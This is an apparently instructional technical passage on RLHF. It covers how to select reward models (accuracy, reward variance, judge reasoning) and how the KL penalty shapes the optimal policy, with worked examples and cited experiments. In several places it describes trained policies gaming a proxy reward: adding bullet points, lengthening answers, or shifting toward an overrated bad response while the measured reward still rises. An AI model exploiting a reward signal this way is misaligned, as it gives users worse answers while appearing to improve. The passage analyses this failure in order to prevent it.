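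The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, yet PPO with the top scorer raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch is in their later training. The Skywork-only reward models had a milder version of the problem because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Lowering beta to 0.0325 did not remove the gap for the mismatched models.

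In the best-of-16 test, the 16 answers came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward models were better than the others at choosing among them. Poor ranking of the policy's initial responses therefore can't explain the Llama-based models' PPO results. These models may have given likely responses scores that were too close together, or made mistakes on the new kinds of response that appeared during training. The published results don't show which.

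### How far the reward model has to match the policy

The evidence for matching comes from only three reward models and one policy, and other results count against it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA project, built a 72-billion-parameter reward model on Qwen2.5 and used it to train 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies built on Qwen3, a later generation. The policies' scores on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose by 18 to 20 points.

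Some of the difference may come from the reward model's size. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that larger reward models were better at handling unfamiliar responses. The project also took its reinforcement-learning prompts from the reward model's own training data, because training often became unstable or collapsed on unfamiliar prompts. This fits the weaker results of the Skywork-only reward models. The outcome measures also differed. Arena-Hard scores answers by how much a judge likes them, while the Tulu experiment covered a wider range of skills.

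The project's experience with benchmarks was similar to that of Malik and colleagues. Reward models with low scores on the original RewardBench usually led to poor policies, but the top scorer did not always lead to the best one. Reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters had similar scores, 92.0 and 95.2. When each was used to train the same policy, the policy trained with the smaller model increased its reward largely by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the larger model.

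### Reward variance

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy ignores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward over the policy's responses to that prompt. It is also half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. Since the average uses the policy's own probabilities, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

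Their main theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. If $\bar V$ is the reward variance of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, then

$$\text{time} \ge C \, \bar V^{-1/3}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the network, the maximum response length, beta and the size of the increase. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. This bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and very small training steps.

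The reason is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. A response's probability rises with its logit. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that logit is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

A response contributes little to the gradient if it is unlikely or if its reward is close to the average. When all the likely responses have rewards close to the average, every part of the gradient is therefore small and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues also proved that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient grows slowly instead of suddenly becoming large after a few steps.

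### A flat reward and a slightly wrong one

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the policy starts by giving each a third of the time. The flat reward below ranks all three pairs correctly, while the spread-out reward puts B and C in the wrong order and so ranks only two pairs correctly.

| Response | True reward | Flat reward | Spread-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
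| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Reward variance | 0.167 | 0.00007 | 0.167 |

The average true reward starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, one step on the flat reward changes the logits of A and C by only 0.0033 and raises the average true reward to 0.501. One step on the spread-out reward raises the logit of A by 0.167 and lowers that of B by the same amount, which raises the average true reward to 0.530. The initial gain is about 25 times larger with the spread-out reward, even though that reward is less accurate.

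Without a KL penalty, the flat reward would eventually lead to the same policy as the true reward, but it would take 50 times as long, since the gaps between its scores are 50 times smaller. With a penalty, it would never lead to that policy. At a beta of 0.05, the best policy under the flat reward gives A only 40% of the time, because moving further would increase the penalty more than the reward.

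For the simplified kind of policy, Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The paper also proves that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. But in best-of-n only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This could explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-16 results better than PPO results, although Malik and colleagues did not measure the reward variance of their 17 models.

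### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on response pairs ranked by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs were on-policy, meaning drawn from the policy about to be trained. They also made a "flat" reward model by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts. They then used each of these reward models to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters.

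| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flat reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly. The advantage did not last, because the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model and could then fall.

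Across the six reward models, excluding the true reward, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after about half a pass through the prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. The average of accuracy and variance had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The accuracy correlations are negative partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate reward model that they had deliberately given low reward variance, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful.

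Six reward models is a small sample, and the result was weaker in other versions of the experiment. The correlation between variance and true reward fell to 0.41 with a policy of 1 billion parameters, and to 0.39 with a different stand-in for the true reward. When the policy's supervised fine-tuning used the same data as the reward models, all five learned reward models had similar variance and the correlation was only 0.26. Variance predicted the gain in proxy reward much more consistently, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. It seems to be a good guide to how fast the policy will learn what the reward model favours, but not to whether learning it will increase the true reward.

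Four public reward models show the same thing. The table gives the gain in true reward for three policies with about 1 billion parameters.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
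| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy did best with a different reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was the least accurate, and little of the gain carried over to the true reward. The choice of reward model made no clear difference for a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Instruct, where the gains ranged only from 0.091 to 0.099, which is within the variation between runs.

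### What normalising the rewards changes

The flat reward in the three-response example is easy to fix by multiplying its scores by 50, which makes the gaps between them match those of the true reward. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation has the same effect. Reward models therefore need to be on the same scale before their reward variance can be compared fairly.

Razin and colleagues did this by scoring ten responses to each of 500 prompts, subtracting the mean of all 5,000 scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance in their table is roughly the share of the variation between responses to the same prompt. For the true reward, that share was only about a quarter. The rest was variation between prompts, which does not help a policy choose a response. Their flat reward model stayed flat because they had shrunk its scores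 on half the prompts, and dividing every score by the same number cannot undo that.

GRPO in its usual form goes further by subtracting the mean reward of each group of responses to a prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Shrinking every score for a prompt by a factor of 1,000 would then have almost no effect on training. This removes most of the problem for a reward model that is flat but ranks responses correctly. The researchers didn't test this case, because their GRPO runs used the public reward models, not the flattened one.

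Normalising cannot help when good responses are too rare. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a response that the policy produces once in 10,000 tries, and 0 to everything else. About one in 1,250 groups of eight responses will include it. In all the other groups the scores are identical, so normalising has no difference to enlarge.

GRPO can also enlarge differences that mean nothing. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ by 0.01 by chance, it treats those differences as if they were large. Razin and colleagues warn of a similar problem with multiplying all the rewards. When variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling up the reward scales up the noise. In their preliminary tests, scaling up the reward didn't change the overall pattern.

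*Nemotron-Cascade* normalised rewards within each group and then squeezed them between −1 and 1 to limit the effect of extreme scores. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, this extended stable training from 550 to 950 steps. The Arena-Hard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the extra training may have improved style more than substance. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was already stable without these measures.

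Other papers build on the link between reward variance and learning speed. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and uses this result to choose training prompts. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to increase their variance, which is meant to speed up GRPO. Both methods aim to make learning faster, so their usefulness depends on the reward model's accuracy.

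### Checking the judge's reasons

Generative reward models write out a judgement before giving a verdict, so that judgement can be checked too. Lai and colleagues compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks, including the pairwise version of RewardBench 2, where they scored 88.5% and 87.9%. They then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving on other tests only with Qwen3-14B. With RRM-32B, its performance collapsed.

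The two judges often reached the right verdicts for different reasons. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. The better reply is sympathetic, but a judge may choose it because it has bullet points. During reinforcement learning, a policy can then raise its reward by adding bullet points.

To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison, based on the correct label or on annotators' comments. Gemini then checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive difference as the reference. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The researchers' "F-Score" is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 74.1% but an F-Score of 44.5%.

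They then correlated both measures with the average performance of the trained policies:

| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| F-Score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for F-Score. F-Score still correlates more strongly, but the gap is much smaller. With so few judges, the sizes of these correlations are very uncertain.

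The F-Score also measures similarity to Gemini. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, only 1.6% of its correct verdicts on the PPE votes failed the check, although it was less accurate on those votes than Qwen3-14B. To test the check, people assessed 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs well, with an F1 score (a standard measure of agreement) of 0.90. This supports using Gemini as a checker, but it doesn't support the assumption that each comparison has one right explanation.

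Training judges on their reasons gives firmer evidence that those reasons matter. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required matching reasons, accuracy rose to 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. Policies averaged 53.9 over eight tests before training, 59.4 after training with the judge rewarded only for verdicts, and 61.7 after training with the judge also rewarded for its reasons.

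*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar benefit using people's written comments. A policy trained with its reward model wrote shorter responses than one trained with a verdict-only reward model, and beat it by an average margin of 12.9% on Arena-Hard, according to four AI judges. Reward models that output only a number have no written reasons to check, so the closest equivalent for them is the editing test for superficial cues.

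### A selection procedure

A general benchmark is useful for rejecting bad candidates. The relevant scores are those for the domains the policy will work in, and developers can ignore small differences in the average. Instead of downloading a high-scoring reward model, Malik and colleagues advise training a new one with the same data and settings, starting from a model in the policy's own lineage. The evidence on matching lineages is mixed, so the shortlist can include both versions if the budget allows.

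The next check is accuracy on the policy's own responses. The developer samples pairs of responses from the policy about to be trained, using the prompts planned for reinforcement learning, and has people compare them. In the experiment with five learned reward models, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy had the lowest on-policy accuracy, so a benchmark can rank candidates in the wrong order. With 500 comparisons, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The candidates should all score the same pairs, which makes the estimated differences between them more precise.

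Measuring reward variance needs no new labels. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts are enough for a rough estimate, provided the candidate reward models are first put on the same scale. The average can hide a problem on particular prompts, so it also helps to count the prompts where all ten scores are nearly the same. Low variance on a prompt is appropriate if the responses are equally good, but it is a warning sign if people can easily tell which are better. High variance does not justify choosing a reward model with poor on-policy accuracy, since RM-Gemma-2B had high variance and still gave poor results.

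Each of the two or three remaining candidates then needs a short training run from the same starting policy. Because a given beta restrains the policy less when the reward scale is larger, the rewards should be normalised first and the policies compared at similar KL divergence. *Rufus-Air* tracks response length and, every five steps, the reward model's score on held-out prompts. That score does not measure true reward even on new prompts, so people, or at least a judge unrelated to any of the candidates, should compare the resulting policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* notes that reinforcement learning also adds random variation. If two candidates finish close together, repeating the runs with different seeds will show whether the difference is real.

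## What the KL penalty does to the policy

For a given reward model, reference policy and value of beta, a single policy maximises the RLHF objective. Its exact formula explains how the KL penalty limits damage and why the penalty can leave a model with little variety in its outputs.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the expected reward minus beta times the average log ratio of the policy to the reference policy. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise:

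$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the log ratio, which then compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. These products do not add up to 1 over all responses, so Lambert divides them by their total, $Z(x)$, to get a proper distribution:

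$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

We now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, it cannot be computed for a real language model, so reinforcement learning approaches $\pi^*$ by sampling.

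Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is dull but harmless, B is good, and C is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

With beta at 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing by their total of 1.69 gives the third row of the table.

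| Beta | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 2.07 | −0.28 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as beta falls, but the true reward peaks at about 0.37 when beta is near 1.3. Below a beta of about 0.8, the policy is worse than the reference policy, though a developer who tracked only the proxy reward would still see steady progress. With beta close to zero, the policy would almost always give C.

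### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. When $\beta = 1$, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is that probability, and the formula is Bayes' rule for the distribution of texts given that they are inoffensive.

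We can apply this reading to the three-response example by subtracting 3 from every proxy reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The likelihoods are then 0.05 for A, 0.14 for B and 1 for C. C has the strongest evidence in its favour, but its prior is so low that its posterior probability is only 0.12. Halving beta squares the likelihoods, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice, and raises C's probability to 0.59. Choosing a low beta therefore means placing great confidence in the reward model.

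Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or splits its probability among those that tie, even if the reward is perfect and training explores every response. They argue that a language model should keep a range of answers, partly because the spread of its probabilities shows how uncertain it is.

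The Bayesian reading also distinguishes defining the wrong target, for example with a reward that overrates C, from failing to reach the target in training. But it does not determine which beta to use, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why reward in one well-known set of RLHF experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

### What the penalty protects

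The most visible benefit of the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy's text fluent. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the signs of an over-optimised policy. A reward model may score such text highly, but the reference policy would almost never write it, so a policy that produces it often incurs a large penalty.

The penalty also keeps the policy near responses that the reward model has some basis for judging. In the example, if annotators compared pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, C would appear in only about 2% of them, so the reward model would have little chance to learn that C is bad.

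However, the penalty depends only on how unlikely a response is, so it suppresses a good response as much as an equally unlikely bad one. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with a KL penalty over the whole policy, even the optimal policy gives some wrong answers. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy solves it 65% of the time with beta at 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time with beta at 0.1. A weak penalty does little harm when the reward is reliable, which is one reason developers can use a lower beta with verifiable rewards than with learned ones.

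### Forgetting earlier abilities

Developers also use the penalty to preserve abilities the model had before reinforcement learning. Good evidence links the loss of these abilities to drift from the original model. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, strongly predicts how much performance on earlier tasks falls. Lambert gives an R² of 0.96 for the fit.

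The penalty is not necessarily what prevents forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards with supervised fine-tuning, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions raised its accuracy on such questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy on the general-knowledge questions by 14.6 points and left accuracy on the other tasks almost unchanged.

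Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance to forgetting mainly to on-policy data. The policy learns from responses it already gives fairly often, so each update needs to change it less. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new training answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. The link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

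Later work found more serious losses by looking at individual abilities instead of averages. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle images and text, on one narrow task at a time and tested them on ten other benchmarks. In the worst case, GRPO without a penalty cut the score on a counting test by 67%, but scores on some science and reasoning tests went up, so most of the damage didn't show in the average.

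With a KL penalty, the worst loss in the main experiments was still 36%. In a repeat of the test on another model, Gemma 4 E2B, GRPO lost 52.7% on its worst benchmark with the penalty and only 13.4% without it. These are mostly single runs with betas of 0.01 or less, and a stronger penalty might have protected more. Forgetting was far milder in the four text-only models tested.

One likely reason for the losses is that the penalty averages over the training prompts. If every prompt is about navigation, nothing in the objective directly stops the policy from changing how it counts objects. Kumar and colleagues instead penalised changes in the model's predictions on random sequences of tokens, and the worst loss in the main experiments fell to 9.1%.

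A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy cannot protect abilities that the model gains during training, because the reference policy never had them. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a policy can lose these abilities even when training keeps sampling prompts at random from the same dataset. The prompts that provide a learning signal change as the policy changes, and the policy can lose earlier gains while it learns from other prompts. Training again on earlier successful responses reduced this forgetting.

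### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages the log ratio over the policy's own responses. The forward KL divergence swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and the new policy drops one of them, the reverse divergence is only 0.69 nats, but the forward divergence is infinite. If the new policy instead adds a response that the reference policy never gives, the reverse divergence is infinite, but the forward divergence can stay small.

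Reverse KL therefore mainly discourages strange new responses, while forward KL mainly discourages losing old ones. In the three-response example, a forward penalty with beta at 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 23%, 14% and 62%. C's probability is slightly higher than under a reverse penalty with beta at 0.5. Forward KL does little to limit it because C makes up only 1% of the reference policy's responses.

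Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". A mode here is a cluster of likely responses, such as one way of solving a problem. The labels describe what happens when a simple distribution approximates a complicated one that it cannot match exactly. Minimising reverse KL tends to concentrate the simple distribution on one mode, while minimising forward KL spreads it across all of them.

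Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises the reverse divergence from $\pi^*$, and supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence from its training data. In the experiments, reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, though going by the labels for the two divergences it should forget more. Chen and colleagues examined why, using bell curves to represent old and new abilities. When the policy was a single bell curve, the forward version did forget slightly less. When the policy had separate curves for the old and new abilities, the reverse version moved the new curve into place and left the old one nearly intact, while the forward version took probability from the old one.

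*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a similar result. Let $w$ be the probability that the policy assigns to old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours do not overlap, training on new data alone adds $-\log(1-w)$ to the forward-KL loss. This term is smallest when $w$ is zero, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model had already learned it perfectly. Mixing in 10% old data moves the minimum to $w = 0.1$. Minimising reverse KL keeps the old behaviour, provided that the target distribution includes it. With a KL penalty, the reference policy supplies the old behaviour in the target, and the rewards and beta determine how much of it remains.

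Whether forward or reverse KL works better also depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL gave better results in mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random.

### Why the objective can remove variety

A model that always solves a problem the same way, or tells every user the same joke, may score well and still be less useful. It also gains less from repeated attempts, since they are mostly alike. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual objective often has an optimal policy with little variety, so better training would not restore variety. Researchers often blame the loss of variety on poor exploration or too weak a penalty instead.

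Their argument starts from the ratio between the probabilities of two responses under the optimal policy. The total $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, how much more likely one becomes than the other grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With beta at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about $10^{43}$ times as likely. In the same way, a small majority among annotators can lead to a policy that almost never gives the minority's choice.

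*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response the reference policy can give keeps a probability above zero. This result is correct, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

If two responses to a prompt have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy, whatever beta is. Ties are common with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets 1. If the reference policy gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Lowering beta makes both more likely relative to wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio between them.

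When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, beta decides which response wins. The two are equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In the three-response example, C becomes more likely than A when beta falls below 0.71, and more likely than B when beta falls below 0.59. The policy therefore produces a variety of good responses only if their rewards and reference probabilities are similar, or if beta happens to balance the differences.

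Switching to a forward penalty does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimal policy takes a different form, with each response's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. The response with the highest reward has the smallest denominator, so it can still take nearly all the probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a lower bound on the best strategy's final probability. If that strategy starts with 20% of the probability and its reward is at least 0.1 higher than any other, a forward penalty with beta at 0.001 raises its share to at least 99.2%.

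GX-Chen and colleagues tested the usual objective by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Their formula does not fully explain this result, because with equal rewards the optimal policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training itself must have removed some of the variety.

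*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that the policy gains less from repeating a common outcome.

### Rewarding rare good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely under the optimal policy. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the algorithm picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely, called the anchor $z$. Every response above the threshold then receives a new reward:

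$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Good responses get a larger bonus the rarer they are under the reference policy, and this bonus exactly cancels their lower starting probability. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat, using a Skywork reward model. The table shows the training reward, the score from a different reward model on test prompts, and the average number of meaningfully different answers per prompt. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to GRPO, and MARA modifies its rewards.

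| Method | Training reward | Other reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the other reward model and 0.25 for distinct answers, so only the forward version has a fairly clear advantage in variety. A measure based on differences in meaning fell below its starting value with every method, including MARA.

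MARA also gives up some of the penalty's protection, because it treats every response above the threshold as equally good. In the three-response example, a threshold of 1 admits both B and C. With beta at 1, MARA raises C's probability from 12% to 35%, and the true reward falls from 0.35 to 0. With beta at 0.5, it lowers C's probability from 59% to 43%, because it ignores how far C's score exceeds the threshold. The method is therefore safest where a high score reliably indicates a good answer.

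### Measuring best-of-n on the same scale

Best-of-n has no beta, but it still changes how often each response appears. The resulting distribution counts as a policy, and its KL divergence from the reference policy has a simple upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The bound comes from ranking all possible responses by reward and giving each a position $u$ between 0 and 1, so that a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n responses then has density $n u^{n-1}$. Under this density, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so the average log ratio to the original density is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

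Many papers used this expression as the exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has only two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence is at most 0.69 nats, however large n is. The expression is accurate when each response is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the n samples, as with long answers. For short answers it can overstate the divergence considerably, which makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

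A developer can use this bound to plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same graph and compare how much reward each gains for a given drift from the reference policy. If a trained policy is 10 nats from the reference policy, best-of-n would need at least 60,000 samples per prompt to drift as far. If people like the best-of-16 answers just as much as the trained policy's, the training has moved the policy much further than it needed to.

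However, policies that have drifted equally far can carry different risks. In the three-response example, best-of-16 gives B 85% of the time and C 15%, with a divergence of 1.29 nats and a true reward of 0.70. The optimal policy with the same divergence (beta of about 0.61) gives C 38% of the time and has a true reward of only 0.04. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of C's exaggerated score doesn't matter, and C can be chosen only if it appears among the 16 samples. With 1,000 samples, C almost always appears, so best-of-n almost always chooses it.

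## Estimating the KL penalty and choosing its strength

The RLHF objective contains an exact KL divergence, but training code has to estimate it from samples. Some common ways of using the estimate apply a different penalty from the intended one, and one applies no penalty. Developers need to check which penalty their code applies before they choose beta.

### Why training uses an estimate

The KL divergence averages a log ratio over every response the policy could write. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early OpenAI paper on applying RLHF to language models, used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That vocabulary allows about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over.

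The KL divergence at a single position is easy to calculate, because each model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probabilities at later positions depend on the tokens before them, so training code averages over responses sampled from the policy. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so the code can estimate it one token at a time.

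The two most common estimators are K1 and K3. If $\rho$ is the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's probability, then

$$K1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

K1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL divergence. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The policy produces each half the time, and the reference policy produces A a quarter of the time and B three quarters.

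| Token | Policy | Reference policy | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Both estimators average 0.144 nats, which is the true divergence. K1 is negative on B because the policy gives B less often than the reference policy does. A small sample with many Bs would therefore produce a negative estimate, even though the true divergence can never be negative.

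K3 avoids this by adding $\rho - 1$. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so it leaves the average unchanged, and K3 is never negative because $\log \rho$ never exceeds $\rho - 1$. In this example K3 also varies about one eleventh as much as K1. K3 can be noisier than K1 when the policy has almost stopped using a token to which the reference policy still gives high probability. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, K3 jumps to 493 on the rare occasions when that token appears.

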